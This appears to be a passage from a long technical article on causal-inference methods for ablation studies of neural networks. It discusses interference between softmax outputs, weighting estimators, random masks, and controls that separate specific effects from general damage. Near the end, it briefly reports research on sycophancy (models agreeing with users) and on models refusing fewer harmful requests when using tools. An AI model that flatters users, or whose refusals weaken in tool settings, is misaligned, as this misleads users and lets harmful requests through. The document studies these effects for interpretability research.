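| C's | 1.049 | 0.721 | 0.259 | −0.462 |
| B's and C's | −0.687 | 0.936 | 0.665 | −0.271 |
| Average of the four rows | 0.497 | 0.792 | 0.390 | −0.402 |

If each of the other components is ablated independently with probability 1/2, the four rows are equally likely, so the last row gives the averages for α = 1/2. Comparing that policy with an intact network (α = 0) gives the four effects on A, which are calculated from unrounded probabilities.

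| Effect on class A | Formula | In probability | In log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-treatment | μ(1, ½) − μ(0, ½) | −0.402 | −2 |
| Spillover on an intact A | μ(0, ½) − μ(0, 0) | +0.126 | +0.816 |
| Total | μ(1, ½) − μ(0, 0) | −0.275 | −1.184 |
| Overall | μ(½) − μ(0) | −0.075 | −0.184 |

An ordinary single ablation gives −0.453, the own-treatment effect at α = 0. In log-odds, the own-treatment effect is −2 in every row of the first table, so the rivals don't affect it.

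Many estimators for interference are designed to measure the effect of treating every unit compared with treating none. For example, an online marketplace testing a discount wants to know the effect of offering it to everyone. Here, the equivalent is ablating all three components, which lowers every logit by 2 and so leaves every class's probability unchanged, even though ablating any one component alone changes the probabilities.

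Hudgens and Halloran average their effects over all the units in a group, but this does not work for classes. The probabilities in one softmax add up to one, so their average over K classes is 1/K under any policy, and the overall effect averaged over classes is always zero. The effects are informative only for a named class, or for a class chosen by its role, such as the correct answer on each prompt.

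### Which outputs can form separate groups?

The assumption of partial interference lets statisticians treat groups as separate experiments. But all the classes of one softmax belong to a single group, however large the vocabulary, because cutting a component's contribution to any token with non-zero probability changes the denominator that every token shares. The assumption therefore can't be used to separate, for example, names from all other tokens.

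A network with several outputs may have several groups. Image classifiers that tag photographs often use an independent sigmoid for each tag, which turns the logit z_k into the probability 1 / (1 + exp(−z_k)). With logits of 2, 1 and 0, ablating A's component lowers A's probability from 0.881 to 0.5, whether or not the other components are intact, and does not change the other two probabilities. If a network has one softmax for an object's shape and another for its colour, the shapes form one group and the colours another.

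In both cases, the ablation must affect only one group's logits. Ablating a unit in an early layer that feeds both softmaxes treats both groups. Even a component that writes only to the shape logits can change the colour logits if a shared normalisation layer comes after it.

A different outcome measure can also create groups inside one softmax. Take A's share of the combined probability of A and B:

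p_A / (p_A + p_B) = 1 / (1 + exp(z_B − z_A))

C's logit does not appear in this formula, so cutting a contribution to C cannot change the share, which is 0.731 in the intact example. Likewise, a token's share within any set of tokens depends only on the logits in that set. In the Sudoku network, for example, a digit's share of the probability within its cell depends only on that cell's nine logits. However, the share does not show whether the network picks that cell.

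Attention carries information from earlier positions in a text to later ones, so positions are not independent groups, even though a language model calculates a separate softmax at each one. Ablating a head at position 3 can change the outputs at position 3 and later positions, but not at positions 1 and 2. If a researcher decides separately at each position whether to ablate the head, the output at position t can take up to 2^t values, one for each pattern of ablation at positions 1 to t.

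One exception to this interference is ablation in the final MLP. No information moves between positions after the last attention step, so a neuron there affects only the output at its own position. The tokens therefore did not interfere with each other when Stolfo and colleagues ablated last-layer neurons in GPT-2 small. This holds only for fixed text. If the model generates the text, an ablation can change a token, which then becomes input for every later position.

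Many experiments ablate a head at all positions and report the change in the output at the last one. That change combines the effect of ablating the head at the last position with spillover from the earlier positions. Ablating the head only at the last position in one run and only at the earlier positions in another shows how large each part is and whether the two sum to the full change.

### Weighting

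The estimators for these effects must deal with the fact that each group shows its outcome under only one pattern of treatments. Tchetgen Tchetgen and VanderWeele did this with inverse-probability weighting, which gives more weight to outcomes that the actual assignment made unlikely. As Liu and colleagues write it, the estimate of μ(a, α) from a group with N units is

(1/N) Σ_j 1(A_j = a) Y_j π(A_(−j); α) / f(A)

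and the final estimate is the average over groups. The indicator 1(A_j = a) keeps only the units whose own treatment was a. Y_j is unit j's observed outcome, and A_(−j) is the pattern of treatments for everyone else in the group. The numerator π is the probability of that pattern under the policy of interest, and f(A) is the probability with which the whole observed pattern arose.

The method needs four assumptions. Interference must stay inside groups, and the observed outcome must equal the potential outcome for the pattern that occurred. Every pattern must have a positive probability. Finally, the treatments must be independent of the potential outcomes, given the group's recorded characteristics. In an observational study, such as the cholera vaccination study in Bangladesh that Liu and colleagues analyse, the last assumption is the hardest to meet, and researchers must also estimate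 f from the data.

All four assumptions hold by design in an ablation experiment that uses random masks, where a mask is a list of the components to ablate. The researcher chose the probabilities, so f is known. If each component is ablated with probability 1/2, and the policy of interest also uses 1/2, every weight is 2 and weighting has no advantage over a plain comparison of averages.

Weights matter if the researcher wants to reuse those runs for another policy, but they can make the estimate very imprecise. Suppose the researcher ablated each of 26 heads with probability 1/2 and wants the average for a rate of 10%. Each of the 25 heads other than the one being studied multiplies the average squared weight by 2(0.1² + 0.9²) = 1.64, and 1.64²⁵ is about 235,000. By the usual rule of thumb for weighted samples, 235,000 of the old runs carry about as much information as one new run at 10%.

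*Outcome-Adaptive Lasso with a Mixed-Effects Model under Partial Interference* (2026) notes that the probability of a group's treatment assignment is a product of individual probabilities and can become extremely small. Researchers studying a village can't repeat the year with a different vaccination rate, but researchers studying a network can draw new masks and should do so.

The all-or-nothing effect is even harder to estimate. Shankar, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *A/B testing under Interference with Partial Network Information*, consider a unit whose outcome depends on 20 treatments, each assigned by a fair coin. All 20 are treated in only about one in a million assignments, so the standard weighted estimator needs around a million units to give a meaningful value. *Estimating the total treatment effect in randomized experiments with unknown network structure* makes a similar point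 about densely connected populations, where the variance of such an estimator grows without limit. One remedy is to randomise clusters of connected units together, but the classes of one softmax form a single cluster, so either all of them would be treated or none.

Shankar and colleagues avoid the product by assuming that effects add. If unit i's outcome is a constant plus a separate amount for each treatment that reaches it, the all-or-nothing effect is estimated without bias by

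(1/n) Σ_i Y_i Σ_j [z_j / p − (1 − z_j) / (1 − p)]

where n is the number of units, z_j is 1 if unit j receives the treatment, and p is the probability of that. The inner sum covers every unit that might affect unit i. For one class and many random masks with p = 1/2, this means comparing the average output with each component ablated and intact, and adding up the differences.

In the three-class example, the differences in A's probability are −0.402 for A's component, +0.252 for B's and +0.110 for C's. They add up to −0.040, a small error because the true all-or-nothing effect is zero. For the logit contrast between A and B, the differences are −2, +2 and 0, which add up to exactly the true effect of zero. Additivity is not a reasonable assumption for a probability, but it is for a logit contrast if later components and the final normalisation do not respond to the ablations.

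Liu and colleagues propose an estimator that combines weights with a model of the outcome. It averages the model's predictions over the policy, then corrects the result using the model's weighted errors. The estimate is reliable in large samples if either the weights or the outcome model is right. When the treatments are cuts to the contributions in a list of logits, the softmax formula is an exact outcome model. Its errors are zero, so the estimate is just the average of its predictions over the patterns of cuts.

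If there are too many treatment patterns to sum over, one suggested approach is to draw patterns at random and average a fitted model's predictions over them. Random ablation does the same thing, but uses the real network instead of a fitted model.

### The rival log-sum as an exposure mapping

Unlike partial interference, an exposure mapping reduces the number of treatment patterns inside a group, because it replaces each full pattern with a summary of what matters for one unit.

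*Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (Aronow and Samii, 2013) applies the idea to a programme against conflict in American schools. Half of 56 schools hosted it, and eligible students were selected at random to take part. A student's exposure depended on whether the school hosted the programme, whether the student took part, and whether any of the student's friends did. For students who did not take part, having a friend who did raised the chance of wearing the programme's wristband by about 15 percentage points, compared with students at schools without the programme. Taking part raised it by about 30 points.

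Let D_i be unit i's exposure and π_i(d) the probability, under the experiment's design, that it equals d. Aronow and Samii estimate the average outcome under exposure d by

(1/N) Σ_i 1(D_i = d) Y_i / π_i(d)

The weights are necessary because popular students are more likely to have a friend in the programme and may differ in other ways. In a simulation with real friendship data, a plain comparison of averages overstated the effect of having a treated friend on the number of after-school activities by 0.42, when the true effect was about 0.5.

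The estimator is unbiased if the mapping is properly specified, meaning that two patterns which give a unit the same exposure also give it the same outcome. In a school, nobody can be sure of this. For one class in a softmax, it follows from algebra:

p_k = 1 / (1 + exp(R_k − z_k))

A class's probability depends only on its own logit and the rival log-sum R_k, which summarises the other logits. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are 2^50,256 patterns of cuts to the rivals, and R_k reduces each one to a single number. In the example, A's probability depends only on whether its own component is intact and which of the four rival log-sums applies.

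The mapping is exact only for class k. If B and C swapped logits, A's rival log-sum would stay at 1.313, so A's probability would not change, but B and C would swap probabilities. The mapping also takes the logits as input, so we still have to run the network to find out how ablating a head in an early layer changes them.

R_k can take almost any value, so two masks seldom give exactly the same exposure. A researcher might therefore sort runs into bins, such as "rivals strong" and "rivals weak", and compare p_k between them. This would have the same flaw as the plain averages in the school simulation, because rivals are weak more often on easy prompts, where the right answer would have a high probability anyway. Calculating p_k for different values of R_k on the same prompt avoids this and takes no extra runs.

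Sävje (2021), in *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings*, separates two purposes that an exposure mapping usually serves at once. The mapping defines an effect of interest, and it encodes the assumption that nothing else about the treatments affects the outcome. It can still define an effect if that assumption is false. The effect is then the difference between the expected outcomes under two exposures, where each expectation averages over all the treatment patterns that give the same exposure, weighted by how often the experiment produces them.

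A mapping that only counts the ablated rivals is wrong for the softmax, because p_A also depends on which rivals are ablated. With A's own component intact and one rival component ablated, p_A is 0.844 if the component belongs to B and 0.721 if it belongs to C. Such a mapping resembles stratified interference, Hudgens and Halloran's assumption that only the proportion of treated units matters.

If both cases are equally likely, ablating "one rival" raises p_A by 0.117 on average. But if the experiment ablates C's component 90% of the time and B's 10% of the time, then when exactly one of them is ablated, it is nearly always C's, and the same exposure raises p_A by only 0.058 on average. The effect is well defined in each experiment but does not carry over from one to the other. *Effective treatment allocation strategies under partial interference* (2025) studies what happens when the average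 treatment rate in a group stays fixed but who is likely to get the treatment changes.

Sävje proves that the usual estimators still approach the expected effect in large samples if the errors from a wrong mapping are only weakly dependent between units, even if they are large. But the errors of classes in one softmax are strongly dependent. If B's component is ablated and the mapping ignores it, the log-probabilities of A and C are both 0.238 higher than they would otherwise be, and any further classes would gain the same amount. Averaging over fifty thousand tokens does not reduce this error.

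Aronow and Samii's confidence intervals fail for a related reason. They require each unit's exposure to depend on only a limited number of other units, and Aronow and Samii note that this condition fails if one treatment changes every unit's exposure. This problem doesn't arise between prompts, because a researcher can draw the masks independently. The sample size for these estimators therefore depends on the number of prompts or masks, not on the size of the vocabulary.

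### Estimators for bipartite experiments

The estimators considered so far give each output its own treatment. In an ordinary ablation, researchers treat components and measure outputs, as in the study of power plants and zip codes. Doudchenko, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Causal inference with bipartite designs*, analyse experiments of this kind in online shops, where a discount applies to items and the outcome is what each buyer does. They often use a linear exposure:

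E_i = Σ_j W_ij Z_j

Z_j is 1 if item j has the discount, and W_ij is the known weight of the connection between buyer i and item j. The goal is to estimate μ(e), the average outcome at exposure level e. One method divides each buyer's outcome by the probability of the observed exposure given that buyer's connections, and another includes this probability in a regression.

For a network, let Z_j be 1 if component j is ablated, and let W_ij be component j's direct contribution to logit i. Suppose that we use zero ablation and hold the divisor of the final normalisation fixed, and that no later components respond to the ablation. Then E_i is exactly the amount that the ablation removes from logit i, so the linear exposure is correct if the logit is the outcome.

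It is not correct for probabilities. Ablating B's component in the example removes nothing from A's logit, so A's exposure is zero, yet A's probability rises from 0.665 to 0.844. The probability of one output depends on the exposures of all of them:

p_i = exp(z_i − E_i) / Σ_m exp(z_m − E_m)

Doudchenko and colleagues assume that a unit's own exposure captures everything that affects its outcome. This assumption can hold for a buyer whose purchases do not affect other buyers, but it is false for outputs that compete in a softmax.

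They also assume that the treatment does not change the weights. They warn that a large sale such as Amazon's Prime Day might break this assumption, because discounts can change which products people look at. Networks often break the assumption too. In GPT-2 small, for example, removing the name mover heads increases the backup heads' contributions, so weights measured in the intact model would be too small for the backups.

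*Estimating Total Effects in Bipartite Experiments with Spillovers and Partial Eligibility* (Tan, Bayati and colleagues, 2025) uses a weaker form of additivity. Each outcome must be a sum over connections, as a rider's total trips are the sum of their trips with each driver, but each term may depend on everyone's treatment. The method is designed for experiments in which only some units can receive the treatment. In one of the paper's two field experiments, accounting for interference reversed the sign and statistical significance of the main result.

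A transformer's logits satisfy this condition even with normalisation and backup heads. Each logit is a fixed bias plus a sum of contributions from components, and each contribution may change when other components are missing. A researcher can therefore divide the change in a logit exactly among the components, but can't use the sum to predict how the contributions will change.

Tan and colleagues also use the condition to convert effects on drivers into effects on riders. In their framework, a driver's outcome is the sum over all riders. The equivalent for a network component is the sum of its contributions to all the logits in the vocabulary. This sum measures only the shift common to all logits, which the softmax cancels, so this part of their method has no obvious use for networks.

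### What randomisation adds when every run is possible

Unlike a medical trial, an ablation experiment does not need randomisation to make the treated and untreated cases comparable. Ablating other components at random is still useful, because those components form the background against which a researcher measures one component's effect, and there may be too many possible backgrounds to test them all. Randomising also requires the researcher to say which backgrounds the result covers.

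Sampling works well here because its error depends on the number of runs, not the number of possible combinations. A change in probability lies between −1 and 1, so with 10,000 random backgrounds the standard error of the average change on one prompt is at most 0.01, whether there are three components or 144.

Each random background should be used for two runs, one with the component of interest intact and one with it ablated. In the three-class example, this pairing reduces the variance of the estimated own-treatment effect by a factor of about seven, compared with drawing a new background for every run. Part of the variance of Aronow and Samii's estimator depends on both of a unit's potential outcomes. They observe only one, so they can only put a safe upper limit on that part, but paired runs remove this limitation by showing both outcomes.

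The choice of background can decide whether a component seems to matter. Suppose any one of three heads can produce the right answer, and losing all three lowers the logit contrast by 4. Ablating any one head alone has no effect. If we randomly and independently ablate each of the other two half the time, both are missing in a quarter of the backgrounds, so the own-treatment effect is −1. This reveals the redundancy without anyone having to guess which heads belong together. At an ablation rate of 5%, however, both are missing in only 1 in 400 backgrounds, and the effect shrinks to −0.01.

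At a high ablation rate, what remains of the network may hardly do the task, and the average would then describe a badly damaged network. Ablating half of GPT-2 small's heads, for example, removes about 72 at a time. Running several rates is better than choosing one, because a component whose effect grows with the rate probably has substitutes, at least if the readout is a logit contrast.

How the masks are drawn also matters. *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference* distinguishes two averages. The first is the effect of changing a unit's own treatment while holding other units' treatments fixed, averaged over the treatment patterns that the experiment produces. The second is the difference between the unit's average outcome when it is treated and its average outcome when it is not. Hudgens and Halloran define the own-treatment effect in the second way. The two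 are equal if the treatments are independent. Otherwise, the second can show an effect even when no unit's treatment affects its own outcome.

Suppose the three-class example has a fourth component, D, that has no effect, and each run ablates exactly one of the four at random. When D is ablated, p_A stays at 0.665. When D is intact, one of the others is ablated, and p_A averages 0.592. A simple comparison therefore suggests that ablating D raises A's probability by 0.073, even though D has no effect. A study that ablates a fixed number of components per run should use paired runs, or switch to deciding independently for each component whether to ablate it. The error is largest when there are few components.

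### Random masks, Shapley values and worst cases

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. In ablation, one removes the components one at a time until none is left, recording how much the output changes with each removal. A component's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders of removal.

There is a close link with two-stage experiments. Draw an ablation rate α at random between 0 and 1, then ablate each of the other components with probability α. Component j's expected own-treatment effect under this scheme is its Shapley value:

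φ_j = ∫₀¹ [μ_j(1, α) − μ_j(0, α)] dα

Here μ_j(a, α) is the average output when component j's own treatment is a. With three components, the integral gives a weight of 1/3 to the background with both other components intact, 1/6 to each background with one missing, and 1/3 to the background with both missing. Averaging over all orders of removal gives the same weights.

The next table shows how four choices of background change each component's effect on A's probability.

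| Component ablated | Others intact | Others ablated half the time | Shapley value | Others all ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's | −0.453 | −0.402 | −0.389 | −0.271 |
| B's | +0.179 | +0.252 | +0.266 | +0.406 |
| C's | +0.056 | +0.110 | +0.123 | +0.243 |
| Sum | −0.219 | −0.040 | 0 | +0.378 |

Only the Shapley values are certain to add up to the effect of ablating everything, which is useful for dividing a known total. Here, ablating everything shifts all the logits equally, and the softmax ignores such a shift, so the total is zero and the effects of B's and C's components must cancel the effect of A's. A researcher who wants to know what A's component does for A learns no more from −0.389 than from −0.402, and would learn more from the change of −2 in log-odds, which is the same against every background.

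All four columns contain spillover, because B's component has a positive effect on A's probability in each one even though it never changes A's logit. Averaging over backgrounds changes which combinations count, but it does not separate an effect on a class's own logit from an effect on its rivals' logits, so the readout matters as much as it does for a single ablation.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) ablates parts of a real language model in many combinations, but for a different purpose. It splits the weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces called subcomponents. The aim is that, for any given input, as few subcomponents as possible are necessary, and the rest can be removed, fully or partly and in any combination, without much change to the output.

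The condition "in any combination" matters because, in the three-class example, ablating all three components at once leaves every probability unchanged. An experimenter who only ablated them together would conclude that the network needs none of them, even though six of the eight possible ablation patterns change the probabilities.

Stochastic Parameter Decomposition and adVersarial Parameter Decomposition both test how much error appears in the whole output when a set of supposedly unnecessary parts is ablated. The earlier method, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, uses random partial ablations, while Bushnaq and colleagues' adVersarial Parameter Decomposition searches for the ablations that do the most damage. Shapley values and own-treatment effects don't measure this error, because they describe one part at a time.

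Random and adversarial masks can also lead to different conclusions about the same parts. Over the eight patterns in the example, the average size of the change in p_A is 0.20, and the largest is 0.45. With many parts, the gap can be much wider. If damage occurs only when 20 particular parts are in one exact arrangement of intact and ablated, a random mask produces that arrangement about once in a million draws. The average error would be close to zero, and a sample of a few thousand masks would probably not include the harmful arrangement. An adversarial search is more likely to find it, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

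## How can a specific effect be told from general damage?

An ablation that disrupts the whole network will usually lower whichever output a researcher is measuring. Suppose a network does two tasks, and the right answer's logit exceeds the next highest by 5 on the first task and by 1 on the second. An ablation that reduces both margins by 2 makes every answer wrong on the second task and none on the first. Judged by accuracy, the ablated component looks essential to the second task and irrelevant to the first, but the results differ only because the second task had a smaller margin to begin with.

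Some ablations damage nearly everything a model does. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, zeroed about 1% of the parameters in Qwen2.5-7B, chosen for their importance across languages. The model's perplexity, the exponential of its average loss per token, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Uniform guessing among the model's roughly 150,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 150,000. Almost any skill would fail in such a model, so the failure of one skill is not evidence that these parameters serve that skill in particular.

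Researchers use several controls against this problem.

| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random components, matched for layer and number | Any components from those layers would have the same effect | The chosen components may matter for every task |
| A perturbation of the same size in the same place | Only the size and location of the change matter | Other outputs may suffer equally |
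| A control task | The ablation harms all tasks equally | The control task may be sturdier, or unable to get worse |
| A second output in the same run | The whole run has collapsed | The softmax and normalisation couple the two outputs |
| Crossed ablations (two sets of components, two behaviours) | One set is simply more damaging, or one behaviour more fragile | The behaviours may compete, or the pattern may be a chance result among many lesions |
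| Graded or performance-matched damage | One ablation is simply more severe | The measure used for matching may miss part of the damage |

The Sudoku experiment used a second output when it compared two forced moves on the same board. The other controls need separate runs.

### Five heads and two tasks

Huang's copying task gives GPT-2 small four random words followed by the first three again, and measures the log-probability it assigns to the fourth. Huang selected five heads using half of the prompts, then tested how unusual their average effect was on the other half. For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five from all 144 heads, and 1,000 sets that excluded the selected heads but matched their number in each layer. Using the same procedure on DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with 72 heads, Huang selected a different five.

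| Average fall in log-probability, in nats (natural-log units) | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Five selected heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Random heads (middle 90% of sets) | 0.029 (−0.033 to 0.113) | 0.080 (−0.026 to 0.231) |
| Other heads from the same layers (middle 90%) | 0.051 (0.001 to 0.098) | 0.054 (−0.017 to 0.128) |

None of the random sets matched the selected heads in either model. The ranking of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small was nearly the same on both halves of the prompts (rank correlation 0.974), so the result does not depend on a lucky choice of prompts.

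These controls show that the five heads matter more than most, but not that they matter for copying in particular. Four of the five are in the first two layers of GPT-2 small, where damage can affect everything that follows. Huang therefore ablated the same heads on addition problems with numbers up to 20, and calculated a specificity score:

specificity = fall in log-probability on copying − fall in log-probability on arithmetic

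The selected heads scored 0.139, so ablating them lowered the log-probability of the correct sum by about 0.273, two-thirds as much as it did for copying. The random sets had an average score of 0.011, and 90% of them scored between −0.130 and 0.163. About 8% scored at least as high as the selected heads. When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 prompts per task instead of 200, the selected heads' score fell to 0.056, and about 27% of random sets scored at least that high. In the smaller DistilGPT2, the selected heads scored 0.492 and no random set reached that score. The evidence for a specific effect is therefore good in DistilGPT2 but weak in GPT-2 small.

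Arithmetic is a poor control task for these models because both get every sum wrong, and an ablation cannot lower accuracy that is already 0% (a floor effect). If an ablation reduced copying accuracy from 99.5% to 60%, a specificity score based on accuracy would be 39.5 points, however much the ablation disrupted the rest of the network.

Huang used log-probability because it has no floor, but a model that cannot add still has no arithmetic skill to lose. Its log-probability for the right sum probably reflects how readily it produces numbers of that kind. The two tasks also respond differently to the same change. The average log-probabilities, −0.83 for copying and −7.44 for arithmetic, correspond to probabilities of 0.44 and 0.0006. Lowering only the right answer's logit by 0.3 would lower the log-probability by 0.18 for copying and 0.30 for arithmetic. An ablation that did this on both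 tasks would have a specificity score of −0.12, so the score is biased against finding a specific effect here. A better control would be a task that the model performs about as well as copying, and with similar confidence.

An error in the ablation code can also produce general damage. The faulty code that Huang audited removed a little of all twelve heads in a layer instead of one whole head. A matched control that ablated random heads with the same code would have the same fault, so it would not expose the error. Before the experiment, Huang's corrected code checks that the intervention zeroes only the requested head's values and that removing the intervention restores the original output exactly.

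### Perturbations of the same size

Even a correct ablation can do harm just by disturbing the layers that follow. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable result in songbirds. Suddenly silencing one brain region immediately disrupts zebra finches' singing, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. The silencing disrupts other circuits that don't need the region in the long run. An ablation resembles the sudden silencing because the network's weights have no chance to adapt.

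Kousar and Zia measured this kind of disruption in MambaVision, an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process patches of the image in sequence. Mean-ablating a block changes the residual stream by the block's average output minus its actual output. Their control adds the same numbers in a shuffled order. If the ablation would add (3, −1, 0, 0), the control might add (0, 3, 0, −1). The shuffled perturbation has the same magnitude and enters at the same place, but it no longer corresponds to removing what the block computed.

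| Blocks ablated in MambaVision-T | Change in accuracy, real ablation (percentage points) | Change in accuracy, shuffled perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| L2B4, the most damaging single block | −1.13 | −1.29 |
| L2B1, the least damaging single block | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| L3B3 | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| All six Mamba blocks | −3.90 | −1.80 |
| All six attention blocks | −20.58 | −7.81 |

L2B4 ranked as the most important block in the real ablations, but the control, a shuffled perturbation, did at least as much harm there. L2B4's rank therefore reflects a large perturbation at a sensitive place in the network. At two other blocks, the perturbations were about equal in size relative to the residual stream, but the network lost 0.58 points from one and 0.08 from the other. L3B3 was the only one of the twelve blocks where the real ablation did significantly more harm than the control.

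The control can detect the loss of a block's content. In DeiT-Small, an image classifier that uses only attention, the real and shuffled results differed significantly in seven of twelve layers. In two of those layers, shuffling did more harm than the real ablation, including the first layer, where it caused a drop of 10.1 points compared with 1.4. Shuffling can be too harsh because it may move large values into channels that are normally small. Kousar and Zia therefore tested MambaVision with a second control that keeps each channel's magnitude and flips some of the signs, and the results hardly changed.

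They averaged ten shuffles per block because a single shuffle can give a misleading result. For one block in a third model, Swin-T, the real ablation appeared to do 1.65 points more harm than the control when they used one shuffle, but only 0.32 points more when they averaged ten.

A block may still do something even when its real and shuffled damage match. Removing all six attention blocks did about seven times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, and far more than the shuffled version, so the blocks may compensate for each other when only one is missing. Whether a block differs from its control also depends on the readout. Almost every block differed in log-probability, by up to about 0.1 nats, but there was almost no such difference in the rank of the correct class. Kousar and Zia therefore attribute the log-probability effects to changes in confidence.

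Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, put a random control at one end of a scale. They studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, and removed a few directions associated with it from one layer's activations. If D is the resulting change in the whole output distribution, their score is

necessity = (D_chosen − D_random) / (D_whole layer − D_random)

A score of 0 means that removing the chosen directions has no more effect than removing random ones, and 1 means that it has the same effect as zeroing the layer. All the scores were below 0.07, yet adding the same directions to a neutral run reproduced 40% to 98% of the change in behaviour, depending on the kind of sycophancy. A low score can therefore mean that the network has other ways to produce the behaviour.

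### A selective ablation with an unselective head

When there are several control tasks, a specificity score is stricter if it compares the target task with the most damaged control instead of the average, which can hide serious damage to one task. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, subtracted the largest fall in performance on any other type of prompt from the fall on the target type. Quirke found a clearly selective set of five heads in 13 of 18 combinations of model and prompt type.

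In one of these, ablating five heads in a Qwen model lowered the log-probability of correct answers to clock-time problems by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 for any other type of problem. One head accounted for much of the drop, so Quirke tested whether it carried the instruction to add. Inserting its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but inserting an activation from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338. The head evidently carried something general about the prompt rather than the operation. Although the ablation's effect was specific to one task, it would have been wrong to conclude that the head carried the instruction to add.

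### Crossed ablations

Researchers cannot tell from a specificity score whether the ablated components have a specific role in the target task or the target task is easily disrupted. In a crossed ablation, they choose one set of components for each of two behaviours, ablate each set separately, and measure both behaviours each time. The following numbers are invented.

| | Fall in behaviour 1 | Fall in behaviour 2 |
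|---|---|---|
| General damage: set A ablated | 6 | 2 |
| General damage: set B ablated | 3 | 1 |
| Separate roles: set A ablated | 6 | 2 |
| Separate roles: set B ablated | 3 | 4 |

In the first two rows, set A is twice as damaging as set B, and behaviour 1 is three times as fragile as behaviour 2. Set A has a specificity score of 6 − 2 = 4 even though neither set has a special role. Comparing the sets on one behaviour at a time is more useful. With general damage, set A harms both behaviours more than set B does. In the last two rows, set A does more harm to behaviour 1 and set B does more harm to behaviour 2, so ranking the sets from mild to severe cannot explain the results. The two behaviours don't need to share a scale for this comparison, because any readout that falls as damage increases will put the sets in the same order.

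Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension. In the ideal case, each lesion leaves the other function intact.

*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* proves that a single process cannot explain a double dissociation if strengthening the process never lowers either measure. In a double dissociation, one measure is lower in condition 1 than in condition 2, and the other is lower in condition 2 than in condition 1. The process would have to be weaker in condition 1 to explain the first difference and weaker in condition 2 to explain the second, which is a contradiction. For an ablation, the single process could be how well the network works overall.

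In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) used crossed ablations to study why models refuse fewer harmful requests when they can use software tools. They selected one set of components for conversation and another for tool use. After each ablation, they measured how far the model's activations still pointed in the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests.

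In all seven dense models (those that use all their weights on every token), each setting's own neurons had a larger effect than the other setting's, as expected, when the sets contained 800 neurons or more. They also had a larger effect than random neurons matched for layer and size of contribution. Attention heads often did not follow this pattern. In 8 of 28 tests, the other setting's heads had the larger effect. In 6 of 28, all with sets of only four heads, matched random heads had a larger effect than the selected ones.

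The results for four heads in Qwen3-32B show why both halves of the test are necessary. The tool heads had a much larger effect than the conversation heads in the tool setting, by 1.58 standard deviations of the difference between them. They also had a larger effect in the conversation setting, by 1.56 standard deviations. The tool heads were therefore the more influential set in general, although the first result alone would have suggested that they had a specific role.

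The neuron result is better evidence but has limits. Rodríguez and colleagues chose neurons by how much they contributed to a harm direction, then measured the effect along a similar direction, so part of the success is due to the selection. They also measured the effect inside the model, and this test did not show that the model's refusals changed. Each comparison used one random set, which is risky because results varied so much from one shuffle to the next in Kousar and Zia's experiment.

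### Competition can produce the crossing

The proof that a single process cannot explain a double dissociation holds only if both measures respond to that process in the same direction. Softmax probabilities can violate this condition, because raising the probability of one answer lowers that of another.

Suppose the right answer is always "yes" in task 1 and always "no" in task 2. On every prompt, whatever the task, a promoter adds 3 to the logit of "yes" and a suppressor subtracts 3 from it, so they cancel in the intact network.

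| Run | Task 1: logits of "yes", "no" | Task 1: probability of the right answer | Task 2: logits of "yes", "no" | Task 2: probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3, 0 | 0.953 | 0, 3 | 0.953 |
| Promoter of "yes" ablated | 0, 0 | 0.500 | −3, 3 | 0.998 |
| Suppressor of "yes" ablated | 6, 0 | 0.998 | 3, 3 | 0.500 |

The promoter and the suppressor only shift the balance between "yes" and "no", and each does so equally in both tasks. Yet ablating the promoter ruins task 1 and spares task 2, while ablating the suppressor does the reverse, so the result looks like a perfect double dissociation between the tasks.

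Switching from probabilities to logits does not remove the crossing if the readout is still the right answer's logit minus the wrong one's. Ablating the promoter changes this difference by −3 in task 1 and +3 in task 2. The "yes" logit minus the "no" logit changes by −3 in both tasks, which shows that the effect does not depend on the task. Researchers therefore need to decide before the experiment whether their claim is about a task or an answer, and choose the readout to match.

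*How to test cognitive theory with fMRI* (2014) raises a similar problem for brain scans. A single process can explain even a pure double dissociation between two regions if activity in those regions does not simply rise or fall with the demands on that process. The paper proposes adding a third two-level factor to the 2-by-2 design. In the example here, that factor could be the right answer, with "yes" correct on half of the prompts in each task. Ablating either component would then lower the average probability of the right answer from 0.953 to 0.749 in both tasks, so the crossing would disappear.

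### Crossed deficits without separate modules

Even when a double dissociation doesn't come from competition, it may not reveal separate modules. *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) used a small network that maps written words to meanings. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words had more semantic features than abstract words, so they made better use of the recurrent connections, which feed activity back into the network, and depended less on the feed-forward ones. Damage to the feed-forward connections therefore mainly impaired abstract words, while damage to the recurrent connections mainly impaired concrete words. The two kinds of connection contributed differently, but neither was a module for one kind of word.

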